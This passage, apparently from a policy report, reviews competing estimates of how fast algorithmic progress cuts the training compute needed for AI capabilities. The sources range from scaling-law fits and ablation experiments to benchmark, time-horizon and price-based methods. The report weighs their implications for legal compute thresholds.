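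Ho and colleagues reply that their fit implies a 10% fall in perplexity from a year of algorithmic progress, much more than year-to-year changes in testing could plausibly explain. When they adjusted for vocabulary size, the halving time was 8.0 months, close to the original 8.4, so tokenization alone is unlikely to have produced the trend. The adjustment does not address the overlap between compute and algorithms, which is the more serious weakness because it affects the exponents used to calculate the rate.

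### Whitfill's objection

The augmented scaling law gives every laboratory the same efficiency on the same date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe. Taken literally, it would mean that no AI company had better algorithms than another, or than a university, in the same year.

If differences between laboratories were unrelated to how much compute or data each one used, they would only add noise. But developers typically decide how large a model to train after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments, so the quality of their methods influences the size of the training run. The equation includes the size of the run but not the quality of the methods, so some of the effect of quality can be wrongly attributed to size, a problem economists call *selection bias*.

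The bias can go in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes to data some of the reduction in loss that came from better methods. The exponent β then comes out too high, and the rate of progress, which is β_year/β, comes out too low. But a laboratory with excellent methods might instead save money by doing a modest run that still beats its rivals. In that case the best methods go with smaller data sets, data appear less useful than they are, and the rate comes out too high. Whitfill finds arguments for both patterns and does not claim to know which dominates.

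To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the real dates and data-set sizes from Ho and colleagues' study. He assumed that data efficiency truly grew by 45% a year (a halving time of about 18 months), roughly half the rate the study found, and invented differences in quality between laboratories. With a correlation of 0.5 between a laboratory's quality and the size of its data set, the estimated rate fell to 16.5%, a halving time of about 50 months. With a correlation of -0.5, it rose to 93%, a halving time of about 9 months, which is close to the published estimate. The size of the error depends on how much the laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

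The claim that the rate might be nine times too fast comes from a separate comparison of two estimates of β. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary the amount of data give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The experiments cannot suffer from selection bias, because every run uses the same method. If the experimental value is right and β_year stays the same, dividing by 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes the estimated rate of progress about nine times slower.

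The factor of nine divides the growth rate, so it would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to about 76 months, more than six years, and reduce the annual factor from 2.7x to about 1.1x. Dividing the annual factor itself by nine would be a mistake, because the result, 0.3x, would mean that the compute requirement more than tripled each year.

Whitfill calls the comparison "very much a first-pass argument", because the two values of β could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the range of compute in their data, over which laws with low and high exponents look much alike. The two exponents also apply to slightly different quantities, since the experimental one covers only the part of the loss above E, while the preferred specification sets E to zero and covers the whole loss. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because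 they found very similar exponents when they included E. The factor of nine is best read as an illustration of how sensitive the rate is to β, and a legislator should not divide the published rate by it.

Ho accepts the criticism of the method, calling the assumption that all laboratories are equally efficient "clearly false" and Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the Epoch AI newsletter. He still thinks the required compute probably falls several-fold a year, because different methods, including direct comparisons between particular models, all suggest rapid progress. That agreement gives his view some support, but less than it appears to, because nearly all the estimates come from models that developers chose to train and release, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost any such estimate.

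More data of the same sort would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias, so the estimate might still be wrong. Whitfill proposes experiments that assign algorithms or amounts of compute at random, or else a search for cases in which a laboratory's compute use changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods. In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill agreed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Until such experiments exist at the scale of current models, the published interval is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty about the rate, because it includes no allowance for selection.

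### What loss can say about dangerous capability

Loss has practical advantages as a measure of progress. Researchers reported perplexity on the same few texts for more than a decade, so models from 2012 and 2023 can be compared. Most tests of skill saturate much sooner, meaning that the best models approach full marks and their scores no longer show which is better. Ho gives this as one reason why data for long-run trends are so scarce. Loss is also continuous, so a slightly better model gets a slightly better score, whereas a pass-or-fail test may show no change for years and then a sudden jump. And because scaling laws are written in terms of loss, researchers can convert an improvement into compute without first working out a new relationship between the two.

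The team published its code and data, which helps meet the requirement that companies and courts be able to check the number. Another researcher has already used them to find a bug.

The main difficulty is that this estimate is based on how well models predict existing text, while a law might aim at models that can help build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Loss on WikiText is an average over all the tokens in a set of encyclopaedia articles, most of which have little to do with either skill. A model could become much better at a rare and dangerous task while its average loss hardly changed.

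Some changes in AI development make loss likely to understate progress. Companies now spend heavily on synthetic data and on training data written by human experts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that such data improve performance on benchmarks and in practical use, but probably not perplexity. Post-training has also become a much larger part of development, and the study behind the eight-month estimate excludes it by design. If these methods keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous skill, a threshold based on loss would fall too slowly. Training on text that resembles the test makes loss overstate progress, because it lowers loss on WikiText without making a model more dangerous. Nobody has measured how far the two errors cancel out.

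The fit also describes the average across a large group of published research models, while a developer trying to stay below a threshold would use the most efficient methods available. The average rate is too slow for the best developers if their lead has grown since they stopped publishing their methods.

The series ends in 2023, and most of its models used far less compute than either the European or the Californian threshold. Extending it would be difficult. A regulator would need each new model's parameter count and amount of training data, which the developers of the most capable models often keep secret. To test the new models on the same texts, it would also need access to the probabilities they assign to each token.

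## How the rate changes with training scale and reference model

The eight-month estimate assumes that a better method saves the same multiple of compute at every scale. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 and compared the compute each needed. They found that most innovations save little compute, and that the few large savings grow with the size of the training run.

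The latest version of the paper, revised in 2026, gives a total gain of 3,360x over eleven years, down from 6,930x in earlier versions. This lowers the annual gain only from about 2.2x to 2.1x.

### Removing one improvement at a time

The team began with *ablations*, experiments that switch off one part of a working system to see how much worse it gets. They replaced one newer technique with an older one in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

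The gains were modest, and the largest was 1.87x. It came from moving normalization (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range) earlier in each layer. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave a 1.67x saving, and a newer way of representing each token's position gave a 1.44x saving. Different schedules for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training changed the result by less than 5%.

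These gains do not multiply. The team built a "retro" transformer with four older techniques restored at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55x as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33x. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The measured gain was 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x expected from multiplying.

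The paper explains the shortfall by analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts were not designed for it. Replacing modern parts with old ones, one at a time, therefore makes each improvement look more important than it was. An agency that calculated an anchor rate by multiplying published gains would get one that is too high, especially since papers that introduce a technique tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do.

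Including rough estimates from other research for better data (3x), better tokenizers (1.6x) and a design called mixture of experts (2x) brings the total to about 76x. The curve fitted by Ho and colleagues implied 22,000x.

### Gains that grow with compute

To explain the gap, the team treated the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. A new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance of an old method at compute C.

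An example shows how f(C) can grow. Suppose the avoidable loss, meaning the part of the loss that better training could still remove, falls in proportion to C^-0.06 under the old method and C^-0.09 under the new one. Suppose also that the two methods perform equally well at 10^15 FLOP. A thousandfold increase in compute divides the old method's avoidable loss by 10^0.18, or about 1.5. The new method achieves the same reduction with a hundredfold increase, because 2 x 0.09 equals 3 x 0.06.

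| Old method's compute, C | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain, f(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^15 | 1x |
| 10^18 | 10^17 | 10x |
| 10^21 | 10^19 | 100x |
| 10^24 | 10^21 | 1,000x |

In this example, f(C) = (C/10^15)^(1/3), where the exponent is 1 - 0.06/0.09. If the two slopes were equal, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be constant.

The team then measured the real slopes by training LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million on the same text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. Avoidable loss fell with training compute C as C^-0.067 for the LSTMs and C^-0.093 for the modern transformers. At those slopes, each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. The retro transformer's slope was -0.089, close to the modern one, so the later refinements reduced the compute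 needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

The team found one other gain that depends strongly on scale, which came from the Chinchilla study's 2022 correction of a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan had published the original rule in 2020, and it put too much of the budget into the model. The team estimated the gain with a formula that combines the two published rules, without new training runs. The estimate is about 1.2x for a budget of 10^20 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 x 10^22 and 46x at 10^25.

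Extending both effects to 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for a leading training run in 2023, gives the 3,360x total. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352x, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x, and everything else about 2.6x. The result depends heavily on the training scale chosen.

| Compute of the newer model | Gain over the LSTM baseline | Annual factor, 2012–2023 | Halving time |
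|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | about 20x | 1.3x | 31 months |
| 10^18 FLOP | about 155x | 1.6x | 18 months |
| 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP | about 3,360x | 2.1x | 11 months |

The middle row uses a figure from the paper's first version. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, spreads the same 155x gain over 2017 to 2025 and so reports a halving time of about 13 months. Counting progress from the transformer in 2017 instead of from 2012 shortens the halving time by five months without any new evidence.

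### A threshold that falls into smaller scales

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP that falls 3x a year drops below 10^22 after a little over six years. If architectural gains shrink at lower compute, as the table suggests, a rate measured on the largest runs overstates how much compute developers can save on smaller ones. The formula would keep lowering the threshold at the same pace while the compute needed for the targeted capability fell more slowly. The law would gradually cover models that lack that capability, mostly from smaller developers.

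The same finding means a fixed limit on training would last longer. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability drops 3x a year. If much of that apparent drop came from larger runs, the cap would hold for longer than the proposal assumes, and the case for also restricting algorithmic research would be weaker.

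Some algorithmic progress does reach small models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a 165-million-parameter model in which three techniques together gave a gain of about 3.5x. Josephson puts the transformer's gain in large models at 10x to 50x. He also warns that techniques that work at any size make regulatory thresholds harder to define, because capability can keep improving below them. A slower decline at small scales would reflect this better than no decline at all.

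### The choice of reference model

The measured rate also depends on which method serves as the baseline, because the gain varies with scale. In the worked example, the gain grows with the square root of the new method's compute. If a developer adopted the new method once and then quadrupled its training compute every year, its algorithmic efficiency would seem to double every year relative to the old method but would not change relative to the new one. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss would drop once, at the switch, and then stay constant. A threshold that halved every year to match the apparent progress would therefore keep falling without any further algorithmic improvement.

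*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a realistic example using a series of increasingly large *mixture-of-experts* transformers, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. But the same models have a constant advantage of about 2x over *dense* transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network, so the growth rate in that comparison is zero.

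The transformer is the more sensible baseline for a law written now. Legislators chose the existing thresholds with transformers in mind, so those thresholds already account for the gain from replacing LSTMs. The paper's other gains multiply to about 9.6x by 2023, or roughly 1.5x a year over the six years since the transformer appeared. More than half of that total gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the one-off Chinchilla correction.

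*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similarly low estimate. It finds that changes to the core learning method, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have contributed less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. The agreement adds little confidence because the estimate relies largely on the MIT experiments.

### How far the experiments can stretch

The final MIT experiments took three days on eight chips of an older type. According to Epoch AI, the transformer runs stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10^17. The 3,360x figure therefore extrapolates the transformer curve by about four orders of magnitude. It extrapolates the LSTM curve by more than eight, because an LSTM would need 3,360 times the 2023 model's compute, or about 4.4 x 10^25 FLOP, to match it.

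Small errors in slope become large over such distances. When the team changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or about 1.8x to 2.6x per year over eleven years. Making the same change in a way that also altered the predicted losses within the tested range gave totals from 17x to 2.16 million. The statistical intervals on the slopes are narrow because the curves fit the data closely, and they don't reflect this uncertainty.

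The LSTM slope is the less certain of the two. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and the MIT team concedes that similar effort might have found a better way to scale LSTMs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a modern redesign of the LSTM reaches a lower loss than transformers for the same compute. That design did not exist in 2012, so it does not undermine the historical comparison, but it shows how much the answer depends on which LSTM is used. Earlier studies cited by the MIT team also disagree. Droppo and Elibol found a steeper slope for transformers in speech models, while Bansal and colleagues found little difference between designs in machine translation.

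Correcting other omissions would raise the estimate. The paper counts mixture of experts as a flat 2x, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute, reaching 7x at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20x at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The team did not experiment with training data and left out post-training, including gains from reasoning training. Ho adds in his newsletter for Epoch AI that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which would be hard to explain with scale-dependent methods alone.

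Released models do not yet offer a good check on whether the gain from better algorithms grows with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes in its main estimate that better algorithms raise capability by the same amount at every compute budget. It acknowledges that the gain might grow with the budget, but leaves the question for later work. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows within the tested range, but only weak evidence of its size near 10^25 FLOP.

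### The GPT-2 speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition that tracks progress starting from a transformer. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The main track limits the model to about 124 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, and holds the training data constant. Every record-setting entry comes with its code and training curve.

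Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), estimates that the operations needed fell by about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026, halving about every 18 months. Nearly all the time saved since 2024 came from doing fewer operations, so speed is a reasonable proxy for operation count here. Gundlach used AI systems to estimate the operation counts, and he warns that contestants tune their methods to the benchmark, sometimes with tricks that would not work in larger models.

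The annual factor almost exactly matches the 10^18 row of the table, but the two analyses disagree about 2019 to 2023, the years they both cover. For that period, the MIT experiments predict a gain of 2.85x and the speedrun implies 6.77x. The experiments reach a similar long-run average only because they include the switch to transformers, which happened before 2019. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that some speedrun gains are specific to small models.

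*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a much faster figure. It credits algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall, between 2019 and 2026, in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, or about 2.5x a year. A legislator should check whether such a figure counts time, money or operations, because a compute threshold is set in operations.

Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. *Nanochat*, a small open training project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold saving into four factors: 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from using the hardware better, 5x from learning methods and 8x from data. Only the last two clearly reduce the number of operations required, by a combined 40x over seven years, or about 1.7x a year.

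### Better data as the main source of progress

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs far better than Llama 2 from 2023, although he says their designs and training setups are practically identical. He attributes the difference almost entirely to training data, which developers now select, write and generate to suit the tasks they want models to perform. Millidge says his case rests more on experience than on detailed evidence, and he proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

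Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han report an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one public model design and one public training text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss on different texts is not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data gave a gain of 12.0x and newer designs gave 3.7x.

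Changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57x a year, a halving time of about 18 months. That compounds to about 15x over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44x, which overstates the combined gain, as in the ablations, so a legislator should use the joint figure. Its error range of 1.49x to 1.65x covers one standard deviation and omits much of the uncertainty from tuning and from the choice of designs and text collections.

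Patel and Han's 1.57x a year is close to the speedrun's 1.6x, but the two do not confirm each other because only Patel and Han's figure includes gains from better data. Without those gains, they find only 1.24x a year from model design. Gundlach estimates that adding data improvements to the speedrun would raise its rate to about 2.2x.

Gundlach also doubts that better data explain most of the progress. Later replications matched GPT-2 with between a third and a tenth as many training tokens, but GPT-2's developers had repeated text many times and probably chose a poor balance between model size and data. After correcting for this, he suspects that better text alone gave a saving of perhaps 2x to 4x. He finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised tests, where developers can collect material close to the questions. Dangerous capabilities may resemble those tests more than they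 resemble general text prediction.

For a compute threshold, how credit is divided between data and architecture matters less than how the gains from each change with scale, and they may change in opposite directions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on the best 3%, 10% and 30% of a text collection, and on all of it. The strictest selection worked best at small budgets, but looser ones overtook it as compute grew. Patel and Han offer a likely reason. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can learn from a wider mixture and is harmed more by repeating a small selection.

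Careful data selection may therefore save the most compute at the lower scales that a falling threshold moves towards, which would partly offset the smaller gains from architecture there. Nobody has measured how the two effects compare at the scales that current laws cover. The savings from selection are also limited, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages. They did not test synthetic data or text written by paid experts, so their 1.57x estimate could understate progress at laboratories that spend heavily on both.

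## Faster rates from benchmark scores and prices

Experiments on small models mostly give an annual factor of about 2x or less. Comparisons of released models by their scores on *benchmarks* (standard sets of questions or tasks) give much higher central estimates, from about 3x to 60x a year. The scores come from finished models, so they include gains from post-training, and the benchmarks cover skills such as coding and scientific reasoning.

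### One capability scale for 38 benchmarks

A single benchmark saturates too quickly to cover more than a few years of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, joins 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The equation is:

score(m, j) = σ(α_j x (C_m - D_j))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_j is the difficulty of benchmark j, and α_j is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_j is 2, a model half a unit more capable scores 73%.

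The team fitted all the capabilities and difficulties at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared on the same scale, because other models link their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so the team put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading. On this scale GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

A second equation relates capability to training compute, F_m:

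C_m = k x ln F_m + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k, the team needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. It had enough data for Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so using ten times as much compute adds 0.168 x ln 10, or about 0.39 units of capability.

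The team then used k to calculate b for every other model with known compute. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 units a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, which means it halves every 4.6 months.

This method avoids a weakness of the eight-month estimate, which required separating the effects of compute and algorithms in data where both grew together. Within a Llama family the training recipe stays the same, so differences in capability must come from compute. However, the slope is estimated from only 12 models, and the result changes a lot with the choice of family or method.

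| Method | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| k from Llama 2 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| k from Llama 3.1 | 20x | 7x to 50x |
| Average k of the three families | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| Ordinary regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Direct observation | 10x | 2x to 400x |

The range given with the 6x figure spans the intervals of the three families. Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI gives this range as 2x to 50x, but in the paper it starts at 1x.

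Llama 3.1 gives a high rate because its k is low, at 0.12. If more compute adds little capability, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement over time. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Estimating k from all models at once probably makes k too high and the resulting 2.7x too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this estimate attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. The ordinary regression also has to separate the effects of compute and methods, which rose together, so its 20x deserves little weight on its own.

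The 6x estimate is based on the most capable models of each period. Using the models with the highest b, which use compute most efficiently, gives a central estimate of 9x, with a range from 3x to 40x. The 9x estimate is more relevant to a law that has to keep up with the most efficient developers. Both estimates exclude models known to be distilled, and including those in the main calculation gives about 5x.

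### The least compute at each score

Direct observation doesn't need a value for k. As in the direct comparisons of loss, researchers fit a line through the compute that successive models used, but they hold capability fixed and keep only models that needed less compute than any before them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this for ten overlapping ranges of capability. The results ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The team put them in an appendix because it considered the method unreliable.

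Aaron Scher made the same method his main one in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher matched Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index was then an average of ten benchmarks. He fitted a separate line for the models that scored at least 5, at least 10, and so on in steps of five.

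The line for scores of 60 and above has only two models, so it is easy to calculate by hand. The first came out on August 5, 2025, and Scher's published slope implies that it took about 4.9 x 10^24 FLOP. The second, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, came out on September 29 and took 3.8 x 10^24 FLOP.

1. The first model used about 1.3 times as much compute as the second, and the base-10 logarithm of 1.3 is 0.114.
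2. The releases were 55 days apart, or 0.151 years.
3. Dividing 0.114 by 0.151 gives a fall of about 0.755 orders of magnitude a year.
4. The annual factor is 10^0.755, or about 5.7x.

A saving of less than a quarter over eight weeks thus becomes almost sixfold over a year. If the August model had actually used 30% more compute, the same calculation would give about 32x. Bands with more models over longer periods are less sensitive to such errors, but their estimates differ from one another. The last column below shows the results when Scher refitted the line with one model removed at a time.

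| Score of at least | Models on the line | Annual factor | Slowest to fastest with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16x | 9x to 22x |
| 10 | 3 | 70x | 1.2x to 10 million x |
| 15 | 6 | 11x | 8x to 13x |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6x | 7.8x to 33x |
| 25 | 7 | 210x | 50x to 320x |
| 30 | 5 | 17x | 14x to 26x |
| 35 | 5 | 26x | 21x to 9,500x |
| 40 | 6 | 17x | 8.5x to 17,000x |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000x | 3,300x to 210,000x |
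| 50 | 2 | 2.1x | none |
| 55 | 2 | 11x | none |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7x | none |

The median of the twelve bands is 16x a year, a halving time of about three months. Scher also calculated a weighted average of the slopes, which is 57x a year (he rounds it to 60x), or a halving time of about two months. He chose the weights by judgement and gave none to the bands from 50 upwards. The median is the better summary of these data because the average depends heavily on the band at 45. Without that band, and with his other weights unchanged, the average falls to about 25x.

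Scher doesn't adopt either number as his forecast. After considering other research, he put the likely rate for the following year at 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 x 10^24 FLOP to train, on his calculation. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the tests after training with 7.8 x 10^23 FLOP, an eleventh of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by about 47x over a full year. The comparison shows that reductions this large do happen between models from the same developer. It can't show how typical they are, because Scher chose two models near the frontier of efficiency. The newer model also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and the compute count leaves out any larger model that helped to train it.

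### The dispute over Scher's estimate

A commenter on Scher's analysis objected that two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, produced most of the result. If a developer makes up for poor methods with an enormous amount of compute, the next model to reach the same score will seem to show a large algorithmic advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used far less compute than Grok 3 and reached the band at 45 about a week after Grok 3 became the first model in it. Scher agrees that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

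He replied with the tests in the last column of the table. In eight of the nine bands he tested, the rate stayed at 7.8x or more whichever model he removed. When he left out both disputed models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew the claim that these models drive the result, but still thought the fall in the average was large for the loss of two data points.

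The commenter also suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that suggestion still holds after this exchange. The distinction matters for a legal schedule because a wasteful first model can cause only one sudden drop. If a legislator sets the starting threshold from such a model, the starting level should be corrected, because putting the correction in the anchor rate would repeat the drop every year.

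Errors in the compute figures are harder to dismiss. An early version of the analysis gave rates around 200x because Epoch AI's database contained wrong estimates for a few models. Scher corrected the ones he found. But the method uses the lowest compute at each score, so it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. Overestimates matter only when they affect the first model in a band. Using only the estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident, Scher got a median of 13x and a weighted average of 47x. With every estimate included, even the poorest, the median rose to 70x, and one band showed compute falling by a factor of 26 quadrillion a year. Including the poorer data raises the estimated rate, which is a reason to prefer the lower figures.

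Some of the scores are estimates too. Artificial Analysis had not tested all the older models itself, and the data Scher downloaded did not mark which scores were estimates. To address this, he repeated the analysis with data from July 2024 onward, when most scores came from tests. The median hardly changed, at 17x, but the weighted average rose to 71x.

Developers may also train their models to score highly on well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both would make newer models look more efficient than they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this by comparing benchmarks that had results reported by a major developer with benchmarks that had none. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

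That result offers limited reassurance, because at the paper's average k, 0.12 units correspond to about a doubling of training compute. If newer models gained that much from training to the test over one year and older ones gained nothing, a true rate of 3x would look like 6x. The check is also crude, because it counts a benchmark as a target if a developer has published even one score on it.

The choice of benchmarks also favours newer models. By late 2025 the index gave heavy weight to tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps, and hardly anyone trained models for such work in 2023. Scher defends the choice by arguing that these are the tasks people now care about. That is reasonable for a law that targets a capability defined today. But the rate then partly measures developers' shift towards training models for these tasks, which may not continue at the same pace.

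Many closed models are missing from the data because their developers rarely reveal training compute. OpenAI's o1 would probably have been the first model in Grok 3's band, and if it used less compute than Grok 3, as it may have, the line would have been less steep. In other bands, the missing models may be the most efficient ones, which would mean the true fall was faster. The commenter expected this second effect to be larger, and thought 3x a year was too low for catch-up progress, though they also thought Scher's numbers were too high.

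Ho reached a similar position in his newsletter for Epoch AI. He distrusts both the fitted statistical models and the lines drawn through a few points, and thinks training to benchmarks is a reason for slightly more scepticism. He also makes a simpler comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 from 2020, which used about as much training compute but scores much lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, he estimates progress of 2x to 5x a year. His best guess, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, though he says it might change from one day to the next.

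### A slower estimate from task length

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the *time horizon* instead of benchmark scores. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines this as the length of software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

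The calculation starts from total growth and subtracts the part due to compute:

growth of algorithms = (growth of time horizon / γ) - growth of training compute

All three growth rates are yearly changes in natural logarithms. γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1%, and the researchers put it at about 0.45. If the horizon doubles every seven months, its growth rate is 1.19, and if training compute grows 4x a year, its growth rate is 1.39. Dividing 1.19 by 0.454 gives 2.62, and subtracting 1.39 leaves 1.23, so the annual factor is e^1.23, or 3.4x. Whitfill and colleagues, who used the models in METR's data with known compute, got about 3.5x, with a 95% interval from 2x to 37x. Epoch AI's later summary rounds this to 3x, with an interval from 2x to 40x.

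The result is very sensitive to γ. With the example's other inputs unchanged, a γ of 0.6 gives 1.8x and a γ of 0.35 gives 7.5x. The researchers estimated γ from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. METR measured the Llama models less carefully than it usually does, and the Qwen models' horizons come from their benchmark scores. The largest models also gained less from extra compute than a straight line would predict, though part of this shortfall disappeared after a correction for how each developer had balanced model size against data.

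The work on the combined capability scale includes the same two families. In the version with distilled models, Qwen 2.5 gives 8x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The samples and dates differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the choice of capability measure can change the rate severalfold even when the calibration models are the same. Time horizon is arguably the more useful measure for a law about what models can do unaided, since it is based on whole tasks. However, METR's tasks are mostly about software and provide little evidence about biology.

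### What falling prices can show

Many more models have public prices than public training compute figures. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest listed prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole test. The token count matters because newer models often write far more before answering. Earlier work on price per token had found declines of 10x to 1,000x a year.

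The team concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Among these, the cost of a given score fell 5.3x a year (90% interval 2.4x to 11.5x) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7x a year (5.3x to 25.9x) on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, the cost fell 4.7x a year, but the interval of 0.7x to 32x includes 1x, which would mean no progress.

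Competition and cheaper hardware explain part of the fall. To reduce the effect of competition, the team looked at *open-weight* models, whose adjustable numbers are public. Any company can offer these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The cost of reaching a given score with them fell 4.6x a year for science and 4.7x for mathematics. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves 3.2x and 3.3x, which the team rounds to algorithmic progress of around 3x a year.

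This figure depends heavily on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, rather than only the best-value ones, the adjusted rate was 1.9x for mathematics and 0.85x for science, which means that costs rose for science. The rate also varies with the level of performance. Before any adjustment, costs fell 31x a year in the highest band of science scores and only 1.7x in the lowest.

Price is a weak proxy for training compute even if the adjustments are right, because customers pay for running a model, while a threshold counts the operations used to train it. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, but the cost of running a model, per token, depends mainly on its size. A developer that halves the size of its model and doubles the data uses the same training compute, but the model costs about half as much to run. If it performs equally well,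 the price of that performance halves even though the compute needed to train for it hasn't changed.

Prices can also rise while training compute falls. On Scher's estimates, the newer Qwen model took an eleventh of its predecessor's training compute, but running the full index on it cost about $38 instead of $3.40, because it produced about seven times as many tokens and each token cost more. Someone looking only at the price would conclude that efficiency had fallen. The fact that prices and language-model loss both give a rate of 3x is therefore weak support for either estimate, and a legislator shouldn't take an anchor rate from price data.

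### Two forecasts for September 2026

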